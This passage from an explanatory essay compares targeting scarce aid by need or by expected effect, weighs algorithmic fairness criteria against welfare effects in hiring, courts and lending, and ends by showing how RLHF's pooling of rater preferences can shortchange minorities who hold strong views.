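Haushofer and colleagues made the same calculation for Kenya with a function usually used to describe attitudes to risk. They express the strength of risk aversion as the sum a person would accept in place of a coin toss for $0 or $100. Someone who doesn't mind risk would accept $50, and someone with the strongest aversion they considered would accept $33. If outcomes are measured by consumption, a planner choosing between the two halves would prefer the most deprived half only if this sum was below about $36. A laboratory estimate from Nairobi implies about $49.

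How a society weighs one person against another does not have to follow from people's attitudes to their own risks, so a government could reasonably choose a stronger aversion to inequality. But even at $33, a planner free to choose any households would give 64% of the transfers to households outside the most deprived half. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude in the abstract of the published version that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive in this setting "unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive".

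The conclusion applies to one programme that paid out once, in an area where most people own land and every household in the study was fairly poor. The researchers followed households for less than three years. They also warn that choosing people by how much they gain may deepen existing inequalities, because widows' households and those with few adults of working age gained less from the money.

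### The case for need

Some people think the worst off have the strongest claim to help, even if others would gain more from it. A nurse who sits with a dying patient may do less measurable good than one who helps a healthier patient recover, but few people would call the time wasted. A welfare weight can represent part of this view, but not the belief that people in great need are owed help whatever it achieves. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, accept that a measure of vulnerability may be the better guide for policymakers who hold this belief.

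Effects are also harder to estimate than risk, which is a practical argument for targeting by risk. Suppose an agency has data on 400 long-term unemployed people. If none of them took the course, the margin of error on their employment rate is about four percentage points. If half of them took it, the margin of error on the course's effect on that rate is about nine points. Old records are often enough to predict risk, but estimating effects usually requires an experiment or strong assumptions.

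Sharma and Wilder tested how much this matters with data from five randomised trials. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and smaller school classes in Tennessee. In most trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more, but the estimates were very imprecise. The job training trial showed no such pattern. Risk targeting tended to do slightly better than a lottery, and effect targeting clearly beat risk targeting only in the Tennessee schools.

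They then simulated a much better model by letting it use information about people's actual outcomes. Effect targeting now did better in all five trials, and usually still did when they removed up to 40% of the data in a way that biased the estimates. These gains are an upper limit, since outcomes depend partly on luck that no real model could predict. When effect targeting worked at all, only large welfare weights could reverse the result. A gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk almost always had to count at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th.

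The choice of method can also lead an agency to overestimate the gains from targeting. In Kenya, a standard regression picked out households whose predicted gains were more than twice their actual gains. These households gained 20% less on average than those chosen with the method designed to estimate effects. An agency that cannot run a large trial, or check its predictions on new people, might do better to target by risk than by poor estimates of effect.

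A small effect on the worst off may also mean that they have been offered the wrong help. Raji and colleagues suggest redesigning the intervention, for example by offering more intensive support. In the course example, the agency could send the long-term unemployed on the course and spend other money on health care or adapted workplaces for people with health problems. This seems better than giving them a course that hardly helps or ranking them last for everything, but an agency with a single programme and a fixed budget may have no other money to spend.

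### More places or better predictions

An agency with spare money could spend it on better predictions or more places on the course. The table shows how many jobs the course would add at different sizes.

| Places | Lottery | Risk targeting | Effect targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.75 | 2 | 25 |
| 200 | 13.5 | 27 | 30 |
| 300 | 20.25 | 22 | 32 |
| 400 | 27 | 27 | 32, with 100 places left empty |

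If the agency already targets by effect, a second hundred places adds five jobs and a third adds two. A fourth hundred would reduce the total by five if the agency filled it with mid-career workers. If the agency targets by risk, a second hundred places adds 25 jobs, slightly more than the 23 it would gain by keeping 100 places and switching to effect targeting. Switching would probably be much cheaper than adding places, but the agency would first have to find out what the effects are.

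Perdomo compares the two kinds of spending with a "prediction-access ratio", the welfare gained from a small increase in places divided by the welfare gained from a small improvement in prediction. More places are the better buy if they cost less than this ratio times as much as the better prediction. In a model where benefits follow a bell curve, the ratio is

γ / α,

where γ² is the share of the variation in benefits that the predictions explain and α is the share of people who can be helped. If predictions explain 4% of the variation and there are places for 2% of people, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.02 = 10.

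The reason is that when places are very scarce, many people just below the cut-off would gain almost as much as those just above it. This is not true of the course, where the gain drops from 25 points to five after the first hundred places. Perdomo limits the result to programmes that help most people, have known costs and have effects that the model describes correctly. The result would not apply to an invasive medical test, for example, where a good prediction also protects people from harm.

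Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, ask the same question about need. They measure success by the share of the worst-off people whom an agency reaches. Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population, can examine one person in five, and has predictions that explain 25% of the variation in outcomes. By their formula, it would find 44% of the worst-off group. Predictions that explained 45% of the variation would raise this to 54%, while examining twice as many people with the original predictions would raise it to 69%.

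In one model, better prediction is most valuable when the existing predictions are almost useless or almost perfect. Most real systems are in between and explain about 20% of the variation. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers gave similar results, and the advantage of examining more people over predicting better was even greater for larger improvements.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) shows that the answer also depends on the social welfare function. It uses a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a cash programme. In the simulation, the government cannot see who is poor, so it pays $13 per household for a short survey and predicts poverty from the answers. In a typical programme, it has surveyed 20% of households and pays transfers of $100 to 5%.

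When the goal was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, an extra transfer did far more good than an extra survey but cost about eight times as much, so the typical programme had the balance about right. The researchers then switched to a welfare function under which a small gain counts eight times as much for a household with half the consumption. With this function, it mattered which poor households received the money, and the best plan spent much of the initial budget on surveys.

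The same study found that German employment offices could get most of the benefit of prediction from one type of information, a jobseeker's past dealings with the agency, and that adding the other available records helped comparatively little. But the German results concern who will become long-term unemployed, and the Ethiopian results depend on an assumption about how a transfer affects a household's welfare. An agency cannot use either set of results to decide how much to spend on finding out whom its programme helps most.

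More places also soften the effects of a strict ranking. Suppose 100 jobseekers live in a city and 100 in the countryside, and 40 from the city and 10 from the countryside have high priority. They get places first, and a lottery among everyone else allocates any that remain. With 125 places, 70% of the city's jobseekers and 55% of the countryside's get one. With 50 places, 40% and 10% do, so people in the city are four times as likely to get a place. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, prove that such relative gaps can become arbitrarily large as resources become scarcer, even if officials treat everyone within a category alike. Reserving a share of places for each category prevents any category from being shut out.

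### When people change their features to qualify

These calculations assume that people's features stay the same after the agency announces its rule. A family that knew GiveDirectly's criterion in advance might put off replacing its thatched roof. Bong studies people who can change what an agency sees without changing how much the programme would help them. People want a place whether or not it is good for them, so the programme may harm some of those who gain a place by doing this.

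If everyone can raise their apparent benefit by the same amount, the agency can compensate by raising its cut-off by that amount. Suppose a programme helps people whose true effect is above zero, and everyone is able and willing to add up to nine points to their predicted effect. With a cut-off of nine points, everyone the programme helps can still get in, but nobody it harms can.

The correction fails when some people find it harder than others to change their records. If one group can add nine points and another only 3.5, a cut-off of nine keeps out everyone who would be harmed. But it also excludes people in the second group whose true effect is between zero and 5.5 points, whom the programme would help. A lower cut-off would admit more of them, but also some people in the first group whom the programme would harm. Separate cut-offs of nine and 3.5 would solve the problem in Bong's model,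 if the law allowed them and the agency knew how many points each group could add.

Bong's results come from theory and simulations, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

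## Fairness criteria compared with effects on welfare

Setting a separate cut-off for each group may be discrimination or a remedy for it, depending on the definition of fairness. Most research on fair algorithms compares how often an algorithm selects people from different groups, or how often it is right about them. These comparisons don't measure how the decisions affect people's welfare, and an algorithm that treats groups equally by these measures can still make one of them worse off.

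### Three definitions

Suppose 200 people apply to an employer, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 80 applicants would be productive, and in group B, 60 would. G is the applicant's group, M is 1 if the applicant would be productive and 0 if not, and D = 1 means the applicant gets a job.

- Predictive parity requires the people selected to have the same average M in every group, so E[M | D = 1, G] must not depend on G. For the employer, the same share of recruits from each group must turn out to be productive.
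- Equal error rates require the employer to select the same share of productive applicants from each group, and the same share of unproductive ones. P(D = 1 | M, G) must not depend on G. Researchers call the half of this rule that concerns productive applicants "equality of opportunity".
- Demographic parity requires the employer to select the same share of each group, whatever their M. P(D = 1 | G) must not depend on G.

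The names vary. Kasy also calls predictive parity "balance for the positive class", which is Kasy and Abebe's name for equality of opportunity.

An algorithm can rarely meet all three criteria. If the employer selects three-quarters of the productive applicants and a quarter of the unproductive ones in each group, its error rates are the same for both groups. But it hires 65 people from group A, of whom 60 (92%) are productive, and 55 from group B, of whom 45 (82%) are, so it meets neither predictive parity nor demographic parity. Jon Kleinberg and others proved in 2016 that an algorithm can combine equal error rates with predictive parity among both the people selected and the people rejected only if the groups have the same average M or the predictions are perfect.

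### Why a profit-maximising employer passes

Kasy and Abebe's objection about the profit-maximising employer depends on the exception for perfect predictions. If the employer knows everyone's M, it hires all the productive applicants and nobody else. Every recruit is productive, so predictive parity holds. The employer makes no errors in either group, so the error rates are equal too. Only demographic parity fails, because 80 people from group A get a job and 60 from group B. Kasy concludes that predictive parity and equal error rates measure departures from profit maximisation, and so reflect the employer's interests more than those of disadvantaged groups.

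He also shows that an employer who comes close to maximum profit comes close to meeting these criteria. Let a productive worker add 1 to revenue and let w be the wage. Rejecting a productive applicant then costs the employer 1 − w, and hiring an unproductive one costs w. Let R be the average loss per applicant from such mistakes. Among people with the same M = m, the gap between the groups' selection rates is at most

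R / min(w, 1 − w) · [1 / P(G = A, M = m) + 1 / P(G = B, M = m)].

Each mistake adds at least min(w, 1 − w) to the loss, so the first factor is an upper limit on the share of applicants the employer misjudges. In the worst case, all the mistakes involve one type of applicant in one group, and the error rate for those applicants is this share divided by their share of all applicants. Adding the limits for the two groups gives the bound. A similar bound holds for predictive parity.

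If the wage is 0.5 and the employer makes mistakes about 2% of the 200 applicants, R is 0.01. The employer's selection rates for productive applicants can then differ between the two groups by at most 0.02 · (1/0.4 + 1/0.3), or about 12 percentage points.

The bound is nearly useless for small minorities. Suppose group B makes up 5% of applicants, and its productive members make up 3% of all applicants. If the employer hires every productive applicant from group A but none from group B, it gives up less than 4% of its maximum profit. The disparity would be obvious from the groups' error rates but probably not from the firm's accounts.

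### Three criticisms

Kasy and Abebe object that leading fairness criteria allow any inequality justified by differences in merit (M), cover only what happens inside the algorithm, and leave out inequality within groups. For each objection, they construct a case in which predictive parity improves while inequality rises.

In the case about M, the employer at first knows only which group each applicant belongs to. With the figures above and a wage of 0.5, the average applicant from either group is worth hiring, so the employer hires everyone. Then an algorithm reveals each applicant's M.

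| | Employer knows only the group | Employer knows everyone's M |
|---|---|---|
| Hired from group A | 100 | 80 |
| Hired from group B | 100 | 60 |
| Productive share of recruits (A, B) | 80%, 60% | 100%, 100% |
| Predictive parity | Fails | Holds |
| Equal error rates | Hold | Hold |
| Demographic parity | Holds | Fails |
| Employer's profit | 40 | 70 |

Sixty people lose their jobs, and a 20-point gap opens between the groups' employment rates. The firm produces as much as before, so its extra profit of 30 comes entirely from the wages it no longer pays those 60 people. Society might still gain if they found productive work elsewhere.

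The example counts against predictive parity in particular. By demographic parity, the algorithm made hiring less fair, which is consistent with its effect on inequality.

Kasy gives a more realistic example. A company promotes the employees who will contribute most to profit, and its algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. An economist who counts a decision as discriminatory only if it reduces profit would find no discrimination here.

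In the case about looking only inside the algorithm, an employer receives a subsidy for hiring from a disadvantaged group. Half of each group is productive, a job adds one unit of income, and members of the advantaged group start with one unit. With the subsidy, the employer hires everyone from the disadvantaged group and the productive half of the advantaged group, so average income is 1 in the disadvantaged group and 1.5 in the advantaged group. When the subsidy ends, the employer hires only the productive half of each group. Predictive parity now holds, but the disadvantaged group's average income falls to 0.5 while the advantaged group's stays at 1.5, which doubles the gap.

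In the case about inequality within groups, a reform makes predictive parity compulsory, so recruits from both groups must be worth the same to the employer on average. Each group has 40 applicants, and the wage is 0.7. In group A, 20 people are worth 1 to the employer and 20 are worth 2. In group B, ten are worth 0, ten are worth 1, ten are worth 2 and ten are worth 3. Before the reform, the employer hired everyone worth at least 1, so its recruits were worth 1.5 on average in group A and 2 in group B. To equalise the averages, it now turns away the 20 people in group A who are worth 1. Half of group A lose the jobs they would have had, and nobody in group B gains anything.

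The employer could also have complied by hiring all 80 applicants, which would have brought both averages to 1.5. Its profit would have been 64 instead of 65. Predictive parity allows the employer to close the gap in whichever way is more profitable.

### Risk scores and days in jail

Kasy and Abebe also apply their argument to COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that American courts have used to assess the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In Kasy and Abebe's analysis, D is a score above 4, which counts as medium or high risk, M is reoffending within two years, and Y is time in jail.

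The study compares the actual scores with two hypothetical sets. One lowers every Black defendant's score by a point and raises every white defendant's by a point. The other assumes perfect prediction, with a 10 for everyone who went on to reoffend and a 1 for everyone else. Kasy and Abebe used a causal forest to estimate how the scores affect jail time. In cells with two figures, the first is for Black defendants and the second is for white defendants.

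| | Race-adjusted scores | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a score above 4 | 49%, 47% | 59%, 35% | 52%, 40% |
| Share of these who reoffended | 67%, 55% | 64%, 60% | 100%, 100% |
| Mean days in jail | 49.1, 36.9 | 53.0, 29.5 | 65.9, 42.9 |
| Black-white gap in mean days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Interquartile range for all defendants, in days | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |

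From left to right, the scores come closer to predictive parity, as the gap in reoffending among people with high scores falls from 12 points to four and then to zero. Kasy and Abebe's figures only partly support their claim that inequality both between and within racial groups rises at each step. The racial gap in jail time nearly doubles between the race-adjusted and the actual scores, but stays about the same under perfect prediction. Perfect prediction does widen the spread of jail time across all defendants, raising the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and the 75th percentile) from 25 days to 60.

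Error rates can also be calculated from the published shares. Among defendants who did not reoffend, about 44% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants have actual scores above 4. With the race-adjusted scores, the figures are about 34% and 35%. Among defendants who did reoffend, the adjustment changes the shares above 4 from about 73% of Black defendants and 53% of white defendants to about 63% and 65%. The race-adjusted scores are therefore much fairer than the actual ones by the standard of equal error rates, and the gap in jail time is also smaller with them. Between these two sets of scores, fairness and equality conflict only if fairness means predictive parity.

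The estimates of jail time are shaky. They assume that scores are as good as random among defendants with the same recorded race, sex, age, criminal history and seriousness of charge. If judges also respond to other things that go with a high score, the estimates will exaggerate the score's effect. The estimated effects of a high score range from about 70 to 90 days, but in the Dane County trial, showing the judge a different score did not significantly change days in jail. The study also does not explain why perfect prediction raises average jail time by 13 days when the share of defendants with high scores hardly changes.

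Its measure of welfare also leaves out victims. Perfect prediction would concentrate jail time on people who would otherwise reoffend, which might prevent some of their crimes.

### Criteria that make both groups worse off

*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) shows that stricter fairness criteria can make both the advantaged and the disadvantaged group worse off. Hu and Chen study an algorithm that learns to sort people into two classes under a limit on the difference between the two groups' welfare, and they examine what happens as the limit tightens (set-up summarised in *Protecting the Protected Group*, 2019). Always preferring the fairer algorithm would sometimes mean choosing one that is worse for everyone, which violates the Pareto principle.

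For example, a hypothetical lender knows where applicants live but not which group they belong to. Loans in one district earn 1 each on average, and loans elsewhere lose 1. Of the 100 applicants in each group, 60 from group A and 30 from group B live in the profitable district.

| Largest gap allowed between approval rates | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
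| No limit | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 15 points | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the gap is limited to 15 points, the lender profits most by approving half the applicants in the good district, chosen by lottery. If no gap is allowed, it would have to approve the same share of people in both districts, which loses money, so it stops lending. A lender that could take group membership into account would do better, for example by approving 30 creditworthy people from each group.

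Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, argue that fairness criteria can conflict with welfare directly, not only through unlucky side effects. In their example, most members of one group need a treatment and most members of another do not, and a doctor can observe only group membership. Suppose the groups are the same size and the shares in need are 80% and 20%. If the doctor treats everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, 80% of each group get the right decision. Equal error rates would require treating the same share of both groups, and any such share would give only half of all patients the right decision. Concern for equality does not justify this loss, because the two groups were already doing equally well.

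Liang and Lu prove that, for some populations, maximising accuracy under a fairness criterion leads to a different choice from maximising welfare. Such populations exist for every combination of a usual criterion based on error rates or selection rates, a measure of accuracy, and a social welfare function from a broad class in which people with different needs are better off with different decisions. For other populations the choices coincide. For example, if 80% of both groups needed the treatment, giving it to everybody would satisfy both approaches.

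Requiring an algorithm to ignore race is a different rule from the three criteria above, but it can also harm the people it is meant to protect. At a given age and body mass index, patients who identify as Asian tend to have higher rates of diabetes. A diabetes screening algorithm that must ignore race will therefore fail to refer some high-risk Asian patients for further tests, according to Stanford Law School's *Rethinking Algorithmic Decision-Making*.

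### Loans that satisfy parity and harm borrowers

A decision can also harm people later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank whose loans change borrowers' credit scores. Suppose that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan then raises the expected score only of people whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If the bank loses five times as much on a default as it earns from a repaid loan, it expects a profit only when that chance is above five-sixths. It therefore turns down people whose chance is between two-thirds and five-sixths, even though a loan would raise their expected score.

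In a hypothetical disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. A bank lends to the safest borrowers first.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in the group's credit score | Liu and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | +10.5 | Improvement |
| 40% | +14.25 | Relative improvement |
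| 50% | +8.25 | Relative harm |
| 70% | −3.75 | Active harm |

Lending a group somewhat more than the amount that maximises the bank's profit helps the group, but lending much more leaves it worse off than it would be at that amount.

How much demographic parity increases lending to the disadvantaged group depends on the size of the other group. Suppose the other group is nine times as large, and that 70% of its members have a 90% chance of repaying while the rest have a 40% chance. Once the bank lends to more than 40% of each group, each further percentage point earns it 3.6 from the large group and loses it 2.6 on the small one, so it lends to 70% of both. If the groups were the same size, the bank would make more money by cutting lending in the better-off group to 20%, and parity would bring the disadvantaged group no extra loans.

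Liu and colleagues prove that if a bank is more cautious about lending than its borrowers need to be about borrowing, maximising profit never lowers a group's average credit score. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each raise the average, leave it unchanged or lower it. Equality of opportunity can also lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximised profit. However, if the bank systematically underestimates that group's ability to repay, it lends them too little, and both criteria are more likely to help.

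They propose instead raising the group's average score as far as possible within a limit on the profit the bank gives up. In the example, lending to 40% of the group would cost the bank 10. This rule requires a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers, which is the causal knowledge that fairness criteria were supposed to make unnecessary. A credit score is also only a proxy for welfare, since a borrower who defaults may have used the loan to pay for an operation.

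Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, reach a more hopeful conclusion using a version of the same model. Lending to applicants just below the bank's cut-off costs it little, and those who repay come back as better customers. A fairer rule can therefore benefit the bank, the disadvantaged group or both in the next round, without leaving either worse off.

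The simulation used American credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, for white and Black borrowers. Fairness meant lowering the rejection rate of whichever group had the higher one. The most profitable cut-off for Black applicants was about 655 at first. When repaying a loan added 75 points to a borrower's score, lowering that cut-off to about 580 reduced rejections and improved the bank's later results, with the cut-off for white applicants unchanged. If fairness instead meant equal rejection rates, the bank also had to reject more white applicants, and it did best by ignoring fairness.

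These results do not refute the earlier ones, because they count rejections rather than credit scores and leave out the bank's losses on riskier loans in the first round. The simulation also takes 50 points off the score of anyone refused a loan, so anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying ends up with a higher score, on average, by borrowing than by being refused. Liu and colleagues assume that refusal leaves the score unchanged, which raises that threshold to 67%.

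Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a lending policy's success. In one simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that defaults lowered an applicant's score and repayments never raised it. As the bank lent to more Black applicants, more of them defaulted and their average chance of repaying fell. But the bank's decisions became more accurate, because it could now correctly reject applicants who had become unlikely to repay after defaulting on its earlier loans.

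The effects of demographic parity may change again over a longer period. In simulations for *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), it harmed the advantaged group at first but eventually left everyone better off. All three papers rely on assumptions about how loans and refusals change people, and none followed real borrowers over time, so they show that parity can do harm but not how often it does.

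### The case for fairness criteria

One defence of fairness criteria is that people have a claim to equal treatment whatever its effects on welfare. Kasy imagines a university that sets a lower admissions cut-off for minority students, who have long been under-represented, and a white applicant who complains of discrimination. Kasy sides with the university because its policy improves the prospects of a group that is worse off. A reader could agree and still think the applicant deserves an explanation that mentions more than total welfare. Stanford Law School reports that Julian Nyarko, who co-wrote the research on diabetes screening, wants those who favour fairness constraints to say whether they value a fair process for its own sake or because it usually leads to fairer results.

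Criteria that compare whole groups express this claim poorly, because it belongs to individuals. "Individual fairness" is closer, since it requires an algorithm to treat similar people similarly, although somebody must decide who counts as similar. In audit studies, researchers test the claim directly by sending employers applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race and comparing the responses.

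Anti-discrimination law provides a more practical defence. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, roughly the undue use of group membership, from disparate impact, in which a system affects groups differently. An operator can justify disparate impact by business necessity. US practice often treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a sign of discrimination. The employer with perfect predictions hires 60% of group B and 80% of group A, a ratio of 75%, so it might have to defend its policy in court even though the policy satisfies predictive parity.

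A rule that maximises welfare can also be open to legal challenge. An agency that gives every place on its course to the long-term unemployed leaves none for people with health problems, which a court might see as discrimination against disabled people. Separate cut-offs by race, which several of the proposals above rely on, may be illegal in lending.

Whether an operator could have reached its goal with less inequality is also a legal question. Wilms and Heitz (2026) offer a way to answer it in *Fairness vs Performance*. They use the distribution of success probabilities in each group to calculate the best combinations of fairness and gain to the operator that any algorithm could achieve. A lender whose algorithm falls far short of these combinations would have trouble claiming that it had no alternative. Their fairness measures can also account for how much decisions benefit or harm people,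 instead of just counting decisions, which brings the measures closer to welfare economics.

But the best rules in their analysis generally set a different cut-off for each group. In one example, an algorithm did this without access to group membership. With some measures, the best rule even selects people with a lower chance of success over others in the same group with a higher one.

Fairness criteria are also easier to check than effects on welfare. Checking demographic parity requires only a list of decisions and the groups people belong to. Checking predictive parity requires M for the people selected, which a bank or an employer will usually learn. Equal error rates are harder to check, because nobody knows how productive the rejected applicants would have been. None of these checks requires a randomised trial, so a regulator could check many firms in the time one good experiment takes.

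A failed check is a good reason to investigate, but easy checks can raise false alarms. Kasy describes police who search a car whenever the chance of finding drugs exceeds 50%. Suppose all the suspicious-looking drivers in one group carry drugs, but only 75% of those in the other do. Police following the rule would search them all, and the lower success rate in the second group would look like discrimination against it, even though the police applied the same rule to both. Passing a check proves little, because a check can miss real harm if M is a bad measure. Medical costs were a bad measure in the hospital algorithm, which predicted them about equally well for Black and white patients.

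Another argument for fixed criteria is that maximizing total welfare can justify sacrificing one person's rights for other people's gain. A court that only added up gains and losses might jail harmless members of one group if doing so prevented enough crime elsewhere. Requiring equal error rates would keep the court from concentrating its mistakes on that group, but the court could still wrongly jail half the harmless defendants in every group. Protecting individuals therefore also requires a limit on the error rate itself.

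Liang and Lu suggest combining the two approaches without a fixed criterion, by maximising a measure of benefit minus a penalty for unfairness. An infinite penalty makes fairness a strict constraint, while a smaller one allows some inequality if the gains are large enough. For the course, strict demographic parity would give each of the four groups 25 places and add 6.75 jobs. Guaranteeing each group ten places and giving the other 60 to the long-term unemployed would add 17.7 jobs, compared with 25 if the long-term unemployed received all 100 places. Both fairer options would also send some mid-career workers on a course they would do better without.

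## Language models trained on pooled human feedback

Employers, courts and lenders usually settle an algorithm's objective before training starts, whereas developers of language models estimate part of theirs from people's comparisons of responses. All the leading laboratories use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). When raters disagree, the formula for combining their choices determines how much each person's preference counts.

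### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method works as follows:

1. Raters read a prompt and two responses, and pick the response they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model by choosing a score r for each response, so that the raters' actual choices are as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula below.
3. They train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

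The Bradley-Terry formula for the chance that a rater prefers X to Y is

P(X preferred to Y) = e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y)).

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on how much higher the first one scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The formula doesn't include the rater's identity, so it can't distinguish a disagreement between two people from one person changing their mind.

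Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer answer X, with a utility difference of 1, and 30% strongly prefer answer Y, with a utility difference of 5. Each rater follows the same formula, using their own utilities instead of the scores.

| | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of X minus utility of Y | +1 | −5 | −0.8 |
| Chance of choosing X | 73.1% | 0.7% | 51.4% |

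X wins most of the pooled comparisons, although Y's average utility is 0.8 higher. Each rater has one vote per comparison, however much the answer matters to them. If the minority's difference in utility were 50 instead of 5, X would still win 51.2% of the time.

To match a win rate of 51.4%, the reward model scores X 0.055 higher than Y, but training can make the language model give X much more often than Y. In the ideal case, the trained model gives an answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(s·r), where r is the answer's score and s is larger when the penalty in step 3 is weaker. A model that originally gave X and Y equally often will give X 51% of the time if s is 1, 75% if s is 20 and 99.6% if s is 100. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers also replace the raters' individual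 choices with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This would record X's narrow win as unanimous.

### How much welfare pooling can lose

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rating but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Pooled feedback therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less often. Most users gain slightly, while low-income students lose information they need to work out whether they can afford to go.

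Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. The winner can therefore depend on which other answers the raters saw. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the time. If C is included, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so B comes first even though every rater's preference between A and B is the same as before.

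Language models produce many paraphrases, so one answer might be a slightly worse rewording of another. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but developers must decide how to measure similarity. Real reward models also score all answers with one shared set of parameters. In some constructed cases, this makes a model rank an answer below another that every rater likes less.

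Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that scores learned from pooled feedback usually rank answers by average utility if raters' departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. They add that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not solve the problem, because different populations can produce identical data. If every rater preferred X by 0.055, X would also win 51.4% of comparisons, but it would have the higher average utility. Developers could tell the two populations apart by asking each rater to make the same comparison twice and recording both answers as a pair. If a rater's errors were independent, 37% of the divided population would choose X both times, compared with 26% of the nearly indifferent one. Errors might not be independent in practice, because raters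 might remember their first answer. Halpern and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that, under certain conditions, two different comparisons per rater can be used to identify the mix of preferences in a population.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much welfare a method can lose. They define its distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained model, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably raters pick the answer they prefer. With one comparison per rater and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

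(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

If β is 5, this limit is 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average utility, even with unlimited raters. The example of X and Y fits this scale if the majority values X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the minority values X at 0 and Y at 1. Always answering X then gives an average utility of 0.14, while always answering Y gives 0.30, about 2.1 times as much.

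The proof uses populations whose ratings contain no useful information. Suppose β is 5 and 9.2% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values it at 0 and the others at 0.04. Every comparison splits about evenly, so nobody can identify the special answer from the ratings, even though its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other.

Without the penalty in step 3, the distortion of pooled training can be about twice the limit when β is high. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially in β if most comparisons involve an answer that the original model rarely gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons at the expense of accuracy on the answers the language model actually chooses between. These are worst cases built for a proof, and they do not estimate the loss in any existing chatbot.

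### Impact vectors

Wojtowicz and colleagues provide a way to calculate who gains and who loses. They describe the difference between two answers by a list of features, α, and the preferences of person n by a list of weights, θₙ, with one weight per feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results, written θₙ · α, gives the person's utility difference between the answers. If the model gives the first answer with probability p, its impact vector is the average over all questions

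ψ = E[α · (p − ½)],

and the person's welfare is

Uₙ = θₙ · ψ.

A welfare of zero is what the person would get if a coin toss decided every answer.

Suppose users ask two questions equally often. On the first, answer X is one unit more detailed than answer Y. On the second, answer V is one unit more cautious than answer W. The majority gives detail a weight of 1 and caution a weight of 3, while the minority gives them weights of −5 and −6. Pooled ratings favour X 51.4% of the time and V 66.8% of the time. The impact is therefore ½ × 0.014 = 0.007 on detail and ½ × 0.168 = 0.084 on caution. The majority's welfare is 1 × 0.007 + 3 × 0.084 = 0.26, and the minority's is −5 × 0.007 − 6 × 0.084 = −0.54.

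| Method | Gives X | Gives V | Majority's welfare | Minority's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 51% | 67% | +0.26 | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Highest average welfare | 0% | 100% | +0.50 | −0.25 | +0.28 |
| Highest average with a floor of zero | 0% | 92% | +0.38 | 0 | +0.26 |
| Highest welfare for the worse-off group | 0% | 83% | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Both groups do worse under pooled training than under any other method in the table, except that the majority does about the same under the last method. The other methods all follow the minority's preference on detail, which is five times as strong, and mostly follow the majority's preference on caution.

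Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training has the same impact as picking a rater at random for each question and giving the answer that rater chooses. In the example, 95.3% of the majority's choices and 0.2% of the minority's favour V, and 0.7 × 95.3% + 0.3 × 0.2% gives the 66.8% above. The result holds because the model fits the data best only when the features of its choices match, on average, those of the raters' choices. It assumes that each question is as common in training as in use. It applies to a model that reproduces the raters' choice frequencies, whereas a developer who pushes harder towards high scores gets a model that gives the top-scoring answer almost every time.

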